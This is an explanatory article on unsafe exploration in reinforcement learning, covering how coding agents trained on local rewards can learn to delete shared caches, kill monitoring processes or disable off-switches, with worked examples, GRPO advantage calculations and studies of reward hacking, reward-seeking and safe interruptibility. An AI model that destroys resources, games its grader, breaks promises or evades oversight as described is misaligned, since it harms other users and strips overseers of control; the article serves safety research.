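# Unsafe exploration in reinforcement learning: how agents come to destroy resources or cut off oversight for a local reward

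## How reinforcement learning explores, and when exploring is unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody supplies the right actions in advance, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results are unknown. Exploration is unsafe when it could cause serious or irreversible harm, as when a robot learning to walk tries a route down a staircase, or a program learning to tidy a disk tries erasing the only copy of a database.

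For a long time, unsafe exploration worried mostly people who work with robots. It now matters for software too, because AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models that run commands on computers. Those commands can delete data, bring down a system that other people depend on, or switch off the process monitoring the agent.

### A coding agent on a shared server

Suppose a coding agent has to make a set of failing tests pass on a shared server whose disk is nearly full. Besides the code, the server stores the system's logs and a cache of compiled packages that other people's jobs use. It also runs a monitoring process that records the agent's commands and can halt the agent.

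The *state* is everything true of this small world at a given moment, including each file, each running process and the space left on the disk. The agent sees only an *observation*, which OpenAI's key-concepts tutorial, *Part 1*, defines as a description of the state that may omit information. For example, a directory listing shows that the cache takes up forty gigabytes, but not whose work will stop if the cache is deleted.

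An *action* is whatever the agent does next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the actions of language-model agents into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and tool calls, which fetch information or change something. The coding agent's tool calls are shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose among them. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of one) and thereby to every possible command.

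An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to the end, and a *rollout* is the record of its actions and observations. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the agent gets a reward for completing the task, sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero for everything else. Suppose the coding agent gets 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. This is a *local reward*, which counts effects inside the task and leaves out harm that falls on other people or comes later. It doesn't count what happens to the cache, the logs or the monitor, so deleting them can score higher than leaving them alone.

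The sum of rewards over an episode is the *return*. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the rollout and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.90 if it arrives ten steps from now and about 0.61 if it arrives fifty steps from now, so training favours whichever route gets the tests passing sooner. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 turns discounting off. With or without discounting, training aims for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over the rollouts the policy would produce.

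*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Alibaba team that trained an agent model called ROME, describes training as a loop of three stages. In the rollout stage, the model takes actions and reads the results, turn after turn, until the episode ends. The scoring stage gives each rollout a single number. The training stage uses the rollouts and their scores to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model then produces the next rollouts. For programming work, the team packaged each task as a written description, a fixed software environment and a set of unit tests, small programs that serve as the *grader* by checking whether the code does what it should.

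### From random moves to sampled commands

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never learn whether another was better. The classical remedy, epsilon-greedy, has the agent pick an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise take the one with the best estimated return.

The rule selects random actions regardless of their effects. A much simpler coding agent might have ten commands, one of which kills the monitoring process. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every step carries at least a 1 per cent chance of killing the monitor. Over 200 steps, the chance of killing it at least once is about 87 per cent, even if the agent has already learned that the command scores badly.

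Language-model agents explore by *sampling*. The training system runs the same task many times, and the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. As *EEPO* (2025) explains, a temperature near zero makes the policy nearly greedy, and a very high one pushes it towards choosing uniformly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, gives typical figures of 16 sampled outputs per question at a temperature of 1.

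The algorithm then compares each rollout with its siblings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the *advantage*, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages rollout $i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the coding agent makes 16 attempts and 4 pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6.

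In the plain form of the method, every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with success. If one of the four passing attempts also wiped the logs needlessly, training makes wiping the logs a little more likely, along with everything else in that attempt. If all 16 attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which gives developers a reason to want more varied rollouts. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes efficient exploration as a central bottleneck in this kind of training. Its method splits each group into low- and high-temperature halves and uses the difference in reward between them as a training signal. It reached the same accuracy as strong rival methods up to 36 per cent faster.

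DeepSeek's model was answering reasoning questions, so a bad sample was a wrong answer and wasted only computing time. The coding agent's samples are commands, and the server runs a bad command before the grader scores it.

Sampled exploration also tries different actions from random exploration. At ordinary temperatures the model mostly produces commands that look sensible in context, and on a full disk clearing a cache looks sensible. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of this from agents of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles in which the visible reward differs from the designers' real aim. In a puzzle where the aim was to complete laps, the agents found a locally rewarding shortcut at once and never sampled the lap-completing policy. The study attributes this failure to the models' initial competence,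 since they could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, and so tried little else. Larger models did no better. Rates from these toy environments can't safely be applied to real servers, but the results suggest that a capable agent's early exploration is narrow and purposeful, and that an obvious harmful shortcut may be among the first things it tries.

### "Safe exploration" as a problem in AI safety

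Researchers in robotics and control had studied safe exploration for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five research problems. The paper describes exploration as taking actions that don't seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. The safety problem is to ensure that such actions don't have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This definition allows some harm. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is losing points, but outside games a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it in a *trap*, a state from which no later action can restore what was lost.

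Amodei and colleagues give mostly physical examples. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot helicopter can have a hard-coded rule that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They argue that such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. An agent running a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

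"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warns that better exploration can be worse for safety. Epsilon-greedy makes its bad moves one at a time, but more sophisticated methods follow an exploratory policy over many steps, and a coherent bad policy may be "more insidious than mere random actions". Suppose permanently stopping the monitor on a shared server takes four commands in the right order: find the process, find the service that restarts it, disable the service, and kill the process. An agent typing commands at random will almost never complete the sequence, but one that explores by carrying out plans, as language-model agents do, can complete it on the first attempt.

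Amodei and colleagues point out that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, can buy a book about them instead of buying a tiger. Robots in 2016 had no such written source to learn from, but a language model's training text contains a great many, including accounts of engineers who deleted the wrong directory. Ignorance is therefore a less plausible explanation for unsafe exploration by a modern agent than by a helicopter controller. Still, knowing that a command is dangerous doesn't by itself keep the policy from sampling it when the reward doesn't account for the danger.

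By the mid-2020s, the standard examples had moved from helicopters to terminals. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, list unsafe exploration among the main risks of training agents to use tools. They stress that Bash terminals (a common kind of command line) and cloud infrastructure, unlike simulated games, allow changes that resetting the episode can't reverse. On the shared server, a reset restores the code, but it can't bring back a cache outside the agent's project or make up the afternoon that someone else's jobs lost. Developers therefore usually run each rollout in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. How unsafe a given command is then depends on how well the sandbox contains the command's effects.

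Some researchers now train agents specifically to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures and aims to improve an agent's ability to discover tools, rules and possibilities in an unfamiliar environment. It cautions that agents better at exploring could interact with their environments in unexpected ways, and recommends permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for high-stakes actions.

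### Accident, habit or mistake

When an agent destroys something, "it was exploring" is only one of the possible explanations, and the remedies differ.

An *exploratory accident* is harm caused by trying an action during training. Midway through training, for example, the coding agent samples a command that empties the shared cache. The tests still fail, so the rollout scores 0. Training then works as intended by making the command less likely in future, but it doesn't restore the cache.

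A *reinforced habit* is harmful behaviour that training has rewarded. The gridworld agents show this clearly because their designers could compute a hidden reward that measured the real aim and compare it with the observed reward used in training. In one set of runs with the 14-billion-parameter model, the observed reward climbed to about 40 while the hidden reward reached only about 25. Amodei and colleagues distinguish habits from accidents in theory, noting that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training should make accidents rarer, but it strengthens a reinforced habit.

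A *mistake by a finished model* involves no learning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete some files and free as much disk space as possible. The agent should infer that it must keep important files. If it misjudges which ones are important, the user loses data, though the agent was neither experimenting nor collecting a reward.

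A log entry recording the deletion fits any of these explanations. Investigators first need to know whether the deletion happened during training, while rollouts were still changing the model's weights. If it did, the most useful evidence is how often such deletions occur at successive checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. Jiang and colleagues recommend running a fixed safety benchmark at regular checkpoints, inside sandboxes that detect and log unsafe actions, and the same method works here. For example, the coding agent might clear the cache in 2 of every 1,000 rollouts at the start. If the rate stays there or falls, the deletions look like accidents. If it climbs to 50 and then to 600, something in training is encouraging them.

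A rising count of deletions doesn't prove that deletion earns reward, though, since an action that contributes nothing can still be reinforced when it occurs in successful rollouts. One check is to replay those rollouts without the deletion. If the tests now fail for lack of disk space, the deletion was earning the reward. A second check is to penalize deletion and retrain the agent, which should make the habit fade if it was earning reward. If the deletion is a suspected mistake, researchers can leave the reward unchanged, tell the trained agent which jobs use the cache, and see whether it still deletes it. An agent that had only misread the situation should stop.

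These categories overlap. A habit usually begins as a single exploratory act that happened to score well, and it persists in the finished model, so a deletion in everyday use may be a mistake or a behavior learned in training. Published accounts also classify cases differently. Jiang and colleagues classify an agent that deletes system files to free space as a case of unsafe exploration, but they attribute the deletion to a reward for completing the task with no penalty for collateral damage. By the test above, that cause suggests a habit.

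The ROME team matched security alerts to particular training episodes in which its agent was running code, which shows that the acts behind the alerts happened during training. The tasks didn't require those acts, but timing alone doesn't show whether they were accidents or habits. To tell, one would also need their frequency at successive checkpoints and the scores of the rollouts that contained them.

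## Why a local reward can favour destroying shared resources

Suppose that deleting the package cache on the shared server frees enough disk space for the coding agent's tests to pass. The episode ends with a reward of 1. The next 20 tasks on the server then have to rebuild packages that the cache used to supply, and each loses 0.2 in delays and failed jobs, on the same scale as the reward. With everything counted, the deletion is worth

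$$1 - 20 \times 0.2 = -3$$

but the rollout records +1. If every attempt that leaves the cache alone fails and scores 0, deletion is the best policy by the only number the training algorithm has, and a stronger algorithm would just find it sooner. Several ordinary features of training keep the missing 4 out of the score, and they need different repairs.

### Costs to other people's tasks

Many of the 20 later tasks belong to other users, and the agent's reward doesn't include them. Scoring the agent over a longer period only partly fixes this. Suppose its designers added up its results over a month, and 4 of the 20 slowed tasks were its own. By deleting, the agent would lose 0.8 and gain 1, a net gain of 0.2. Deletion would score worse than failing the tests only if at least 6 of the tasks were the agent's own.

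*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines reinforcement learning for running services on a cluster of shared machines, where many of the agent's actions affect other tenants. The agent decides how many copies of each service to run, where to place them and how to divide computing power among them. The effects depend on queues, competition for hardware and the behaviour of other tenants, which no simulator fully reproduces. If a simulator leaves out competition for hardware, an agent can crowd out other tenants in the simulation without lowering its score.

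Designers can try to make the reward reflect effects on neighbours by adding a term for a service-level objective, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests within a fifth of a second. Khilji and colleagues call this a category error, because the system must always meet such an objective, whereas an agent can trade one term of a sum against another. If the coding agent's designers subtracted 0.5 for a lost cache, for example, the deletion would still bring a net reward of 0.5. The paper's experiments don't test this argument. They cover delayed measurements, heavier workloads and corrupted observations, but not interference between tenants.

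### Costs that come after the episode

Suppose the agent does all 20 later tasks itself. Their results still don't count against the deletion if the episode ends when the tests pass.

If the reset restores the cache, deleting it doesn't affect later episodes, so the deletion is harmless in the training environment. It becomes harmful when the trained model runs on a server where nobody restores the cache. If the reset doesn't restore the cache, later episodes score lower, but the algorithm attributes those scores to the actions in those episodes, and the earlier deletion keeps its +1 reward.

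In real systems, an action's effects can also be delayed. In Khilji and colleagues' survey of orchestration tasks, adding or removing copies of a service has a visible effect within seconds or minutes. Moving a service to another machine can take minutes to hours to show its effect, and such moves are hard to reverse. An agent whose episodes last ten minutes could collect its reward and start again before any measurement showed the harm.

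Designers can count later costs and still discount them. Suppose the loss of 0.2 recurs on every later task for ever, and a factor $\gamma$ shrinks it once per task. The deletion is then worth

$$1 - 0.2\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots) = 1 - \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This is positive whenever $\gamma$ is below 5/6, or about 0.83. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted value of the endless series of losses is 0.8, less than the gain of 1, so deletion gives the higher return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the losses total 1.8, which is more than the gain.

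A discount factor that looks far-sighted can fall below this threshold if designers set it per step. At 0.99 per step, a 50-step task shrinks the next task's loss to about 0.61 of its original value, and the infinite series of future losses adds up to only 0.31. Deletion then gives the higher discounted return whenever tasks run longer than 18 steps.

Discounting matters most for agents that run continuously, such as cluster controllers. The group-relative training common for language models gives the whole rollout one score, with no discount in the formula. Everything up to the last step of the episode therefore counts in full, and nothing after it counts.

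### Graders that check only the result

Some damage goes unscored even though it happens during the episode, to files the grader could inspect. If the grader only ran unit tests, an agent that passed them after making room by compressing its own build files would get a reward of 1. It would get the same reward if it had instead emptied the shared cache or stopped the monitor.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then tried a pass-or-fail reward on target models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust, but Rosu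 and Wang still had to mix in targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. Although the auditor destroyed nothing, it exploited a gap between what was rewarded and what was wanted, as does an agent that passes its tests by emptying a cache.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require graders of this kind. A reader commenting on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL* objects to the claim that such training rewards outcomes and therefore strengthens whatever reasoning achieves them. This is a common choice in reward design, the reader says, but a reward could instead count a good outcome only if the agent reached it by acceptable means. That's right in principle, but for an agent with a command line, someone has to specify which means are acceptable and check for them in every rollout, which is much harder than running a set of tests.

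### How one accident becomes a habit

A gap in the reward has no effect on training until a rollout exploits it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that the developers of a model called Beam ran more than 100 million rollouts. In a training run of that size, an action with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout occurs about a hundred times.

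The next step depends on the learning rule. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares sibling rollouts. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts. Seven leave the cache alone and fail, and one deletes it and passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the deleting attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.331$, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. The update makes everything in the deleting attempt more likely, including the delete command. It also makes the other seven attempts less likely, including any commands that checked who was using the cache.

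Each time training reinforces deleting the cache, the agent becomes more likely to do it again. If the agent deletes the cache in 1 of every 100 rollouts, about 8 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain a deletion. Once the rate reaches 1 in 10, 57 per cent of groups do, so training has many more chances to reinforce it. When all eight rollouts delete the cache and pass, every advantage is zero, so deletion stops becoming more frequent, but the task reward does nothing to reduce it.

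GRPO can also cancel out the reward lost to damage that outlasts the episode. If the missing cache lowers the reward of every rollout in a later group by 0.2, the group's mean also falls by 0.2, and each advantage is unchanged.

### Why hard tasks make it likelier

With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a passing rollout depends only on the fraction $p$ of its group that passes:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

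The rarer success is, the more strongly an update favours whatever the successful rollout did. If half the group passes, each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1, while a lone success in a group of 64 gets +7.9. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, gives typical group sizes of 16 to 64.

A destructive rollout is also more likely to be the only success in its group when the task is harder. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight deletes the cache and passes, while the other seven are careful. If careful attempts pass half the time, the chance that all seven fail is under 1 per cent. If they pass one time in ten, it is 48 per cent. If the task is impossible without more disk space, all seven will fail.

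When every rollout in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. *Priced, not passed* (2026) gives an example in which language-model agents audited accounts and lost reward for the money they left unaudited. After imitation training, an 8-billion-parameter model reported no problems in any test case. When reinforcement learning was attempted, all four episodes of each case had identical losses, so the algorithm trained on none of them. Similarly, if a coding task has no honest solution, the model learns nothing from groups of honest failures. It first learns from the task when a rollout passes by deleting something.

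An agent that causes an accident like this will not necessarily learn to repeat it. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight rollouts in which one deletes the cache and passes, while the other seven leave the cache alone.

| What happens in the group | Deleting rollout | Each safe pass | Each failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No safe rollout passes | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| One safe rollout passes | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
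| All seven safe rollouts pass | 0 | 0 | none |
| No safe rollout passes; the grader deducts 0.5 for the deletion | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| One safe rollout passes; the grader deducts 0.5 for the deletion | +0.90 | +2.33 | −0.54 |
| No safe rollout passes; the grader deducts 4 for the deletion | −2.65 | none | +0.38 |

When a safe rollout also passes, training strengthens both methods equally, so deletion is no longer favoured over the safe method, but it does not become less likely. Deducting 0.5 for deletion changes nothing when deletion is the only way to pass, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the remaining 0.5 back up to an advantage of +2.65. A small penalty helps only if some safe rollout scores higher than the deletion. Otherwise, the penalty must be large enough to put deletion's score below that of a rollout that fails without deleting anything.

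### What training on many tasks selects for

So far the agent has learned only to delete the cache when the disk is full. Training on many tasks might produce a broader tendency, called *reward-seeking*, in which the model works out what the grader will score and acts on that. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can learn one cheating trick without representing the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic version as aiming for high reward on the current episode. Deleting the cache earns such a model +1 in that episode.

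A narrow destructive habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble the training tasks, while a reward-seeking model could find new things to destroy on an unfamiliar system if that raised its score. But when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one, so ordinary testing can't tell the two apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or its users'. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one style of code and the users favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given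 style showed whose preference the model followed. The preferences had to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might have assumed that users shared it. The team also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, since a model may treat such a statement as a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* covers four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, without safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones. The way they resolved conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in following the grader was clear on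 short Python problems and a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on ordinary agentic coding and coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

The promise task is the closest of these to the cache problem. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but then can't finish the job without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and a leadership that wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they described the reverse. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents that linked finishing to reward hadn't made it more dishonest. The large change was the drop in broken promises when the documents linked honesty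 to reward. A second task, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on one coding-style choice rose from 33 points to 86 for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. The method did less well on a model that Højmark's team had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The team attributes this to weak training.

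These experiments don't measure destruction. Some of the coding evaluations asked the model to decide, for example, whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the team scored only the style of its code there. The o3 results also come from a single training run, so they may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 blog post by vigji, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not replicate, so this kind of reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

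Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, studies which features of training make a trait more or less common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring these training pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

One possible explanation is the variety of training environments. If developers spread a million rollouts evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in just 1,000 rollouts, while a strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced in all million. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very rare start if training is diverse enough. The diversity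 needed, plotted against the starting probability, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor. Current training is diverse, with around a million environments for agents by Lambert's estimate.

The argument from variety is incomplete, because variety should also favour other behaviours that work across environments, such as arithmetic, careful debugging and trying to do what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only in environments where the score doesn't match the developers' aim, as when deleting a cache earns 1 and the resulting harm isn't counted. A million environments with accurate graders might therefore produce much less reward-seeking than a thousand with inaccurate ones. The o3 and Olmo results don't settle this, because neither experiment varied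 the quality of the graders separately.

The effect of fixing a bad reward depends on why the model deletes caches. If deletion is a narrow habit, a penalty that reflects all the harm it does on full-disk tasks should train it away. If it comes from reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behaviour may change only what the model believes about the grader. Such a model would leave caches alone wherever it expected the penalty, but could still delete logs or other people's files if doing so carried no penalty.

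## Why an agent may learn to avoid being stopped or watched

An agent can cut off its overseers by accident. Suppose the coding agent changes a firewall rule to make a network test pass, and the new rule blocks all remote access to the server. The operators can no longer halt the agent, but the agent has lost its own connection too, so the tests never finish and the rollout scores 0. Training then makes that command less likely.

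An agent can also learn to cut off its overseers when interruptions lower its return. An *interruption* is a human or automatic intervention that stops an agent or overrides its action. If interrupted episodes earn a lower return than completed ones, any action that prevents interruptions raises the average return, and training reinforces it like any other useful action.

When an agent cuts off its operators' access, they can't tell from the loss alone whether interruptions during training taught it to do so or something else did. This is one reason ROME's remote connection, described in a later section, is hard to classify. One test is to train a copy of the agent without interruptions. If the copy cuts off its operators just as often, the interruptions aren't the cause.

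### What interruptions cost an agent

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and pays 1 on completion. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that someone ends the episode, in which case the agent gets nothing. Its expected return is the chance of getting through all 20 steps:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose the agent can spend one extra step disabling the interruption. That step carries the usual 5 per cent risk of interruption, but the 20 working steps carry none, so the expected return is 0.95.

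The agent doesn't have to understand any of this. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) points out that an agent with no knowledge of its off-switch can stumble on an action that disables the operator, and find that its trials last longer and earn more reward. Under the group-relative training described earlier, if nearly all rollouts leave the interruption alone, the group's mean reward is about 0.36 and its standard deviation is about 0.48. A rollout that disables the interruption then gets an average advantage of about +1.2, even though more than a third of the other rollouts also succeed.

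Making interruptions rare does little to stop an agent from learning to disable them. If the only penalty for the extra step this takes is a discount factor of 0.99 per step, disabling them raises the agent's expected return whenever the chance of interruption is above about 0.05 per cent per step, or roughly one episode in 95.

The example assumes that interruptions come at random. If operators halt the agent only when it does something harmful, it can also avoid interruption by behaving well. Behaving well is then the better policy whenever it completes the task, because the agent doesn't have to stop the monitor first. But when the disk is full and emptying the shared cache is the only way to pass the tests, behaving well scores 0, and the agent gets the highest return by stopping the monitor and then emptying the cache.

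### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could repeatedly interrupt an agent during learning without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors, though its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

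Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While interrupted, the agent follows a substitute policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving", instead of its own policy $\pi$. The combined behaviour is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi$$

where $I$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the current situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is a cap on the probability of interrupting at time $t$. The agent follows the substitute policy with probability $\theta_t I$ and its own policy otherwise.

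A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule of caps rising towards 1 under which the agent's own policy eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies starting from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches. In effect, the agent should act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

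An agent that correctly maximizes its return under interruption fails this test. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can earn 1 per step by moving through a state where it may be interrupted, or 0.9 per step by avoiding that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the route through the state is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. If interruptions there are at least 50 per cent likely, the route's value falls below 1.75. Avoiding the state is worth 1.8, so the agent does that, even though it earns 0.1 less per step than it would on the other route without interruptions.

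Whether a learning algorithm passes depends on how it values the next state. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a_{t+1})$, the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

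Suppose the coding agent is in a state where running the tests is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, and a supervisor makes it wait half the time. Q-learning values this state at 1, because running the tests is still the best action. Sarsa averages in the forced waits and values the state at about 0.5, so the agent learns to avoid it or whatever leads to the forced waits. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced.

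The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The cap $\theta_t$ keeps interruptions from preventing that much exploration. These assumptions rule out traps. The result describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't restrict what an agent tries while learning. The paper also assumes that the designers have written a correct reward function.

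The theorem doesn't cover the 20-step task either. An interruption in that task ends the episode with no reward, so it is part of the environment and not a substitute policy. Q-learning would learn that an interruption is worth 0 and learn to disable it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes a further problem when several agents learn together, which is that interruptions may change the joint policy that a server learns for the whole group.

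### The off-switch and the absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, includes two grid puzzles that test problems of this kind. In the off-switch puzzle, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a square where it has a 50 per cent chance of being frozen until the episode ends at step 100. If it is frozen, it misses the 50 points and keeps losing 1 point per step. A button removes this risk, but reaching it takes extra steps.

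Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards higher returns, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. To get this result, they had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption imposed, not the one Rainbow had proposed. A developer who used Q-learning without checking this detail might lose that indifference.

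Another puzzle tests whether an agent behaves differently when it can see that no supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal only in those episodes. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time, but A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Rainbow's failure here shows how limited the guarantee of safe interruptibility is. The supervisor changes the agent's reward and never overrides its actions, so Q-learning takes the supervisor into account like any other feature of the environment. In this puzzle the agent can't affect whether the supervisor comes. If it could, the same reward would favour keeping the supervisor away, because the agent could then save steps by taking the shortcut. A monitor that only keeps a log gives the agent no incentive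 to avoid it unless someone uses the log to stop the agent or lower its reward.

Changing the source of reward can remove the incentive in both puzzles. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on a human's judgements of its behaviour. After 50 queries, the agent's preferred route never included the off-switch button in 100 trials. In the supervisor puzzle, 96 of 100 trained agents kept to the best policy when the supervisor was gone, and the other four ran into a wall. These agents did well because the human never favoured avoiding an interruption. That is much easier to ensure on a small grid than across thousands of shell commands.

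### Why the choice of algorithm matters

Leike and colleagues contrasted *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they follow, with *off-policy* ones such as Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction doesn't determine which agents learn to avoid being stopped.

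A *modified-action Markov decision process* extends the standard model of reinforcement learning with a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out when the agent has policy $\pi$ in state $s$. In the standard model, this equals the probability that the policy assigns to $a$, but here it can be any distribution over actions. It can therefore represent an operator's override, a safety filter, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

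An agent could respond to such changes in two ways. It could steer towards states where they are less restrictive, for instance by disabling an off-switch in advance, or it could adjust its proposed actions or the policy itself so that the override isn't triggered. Langlois and Everitt worked out which responses each learning objective favours:

| Algorithm | Favours states with fewer overrides | Adjusts its policy to avoid overrides | Disables the off-switch |
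|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Sarsa, updated with the agent's own choice of next action | No | No | No |
| Sarsa, updated with the action carried out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

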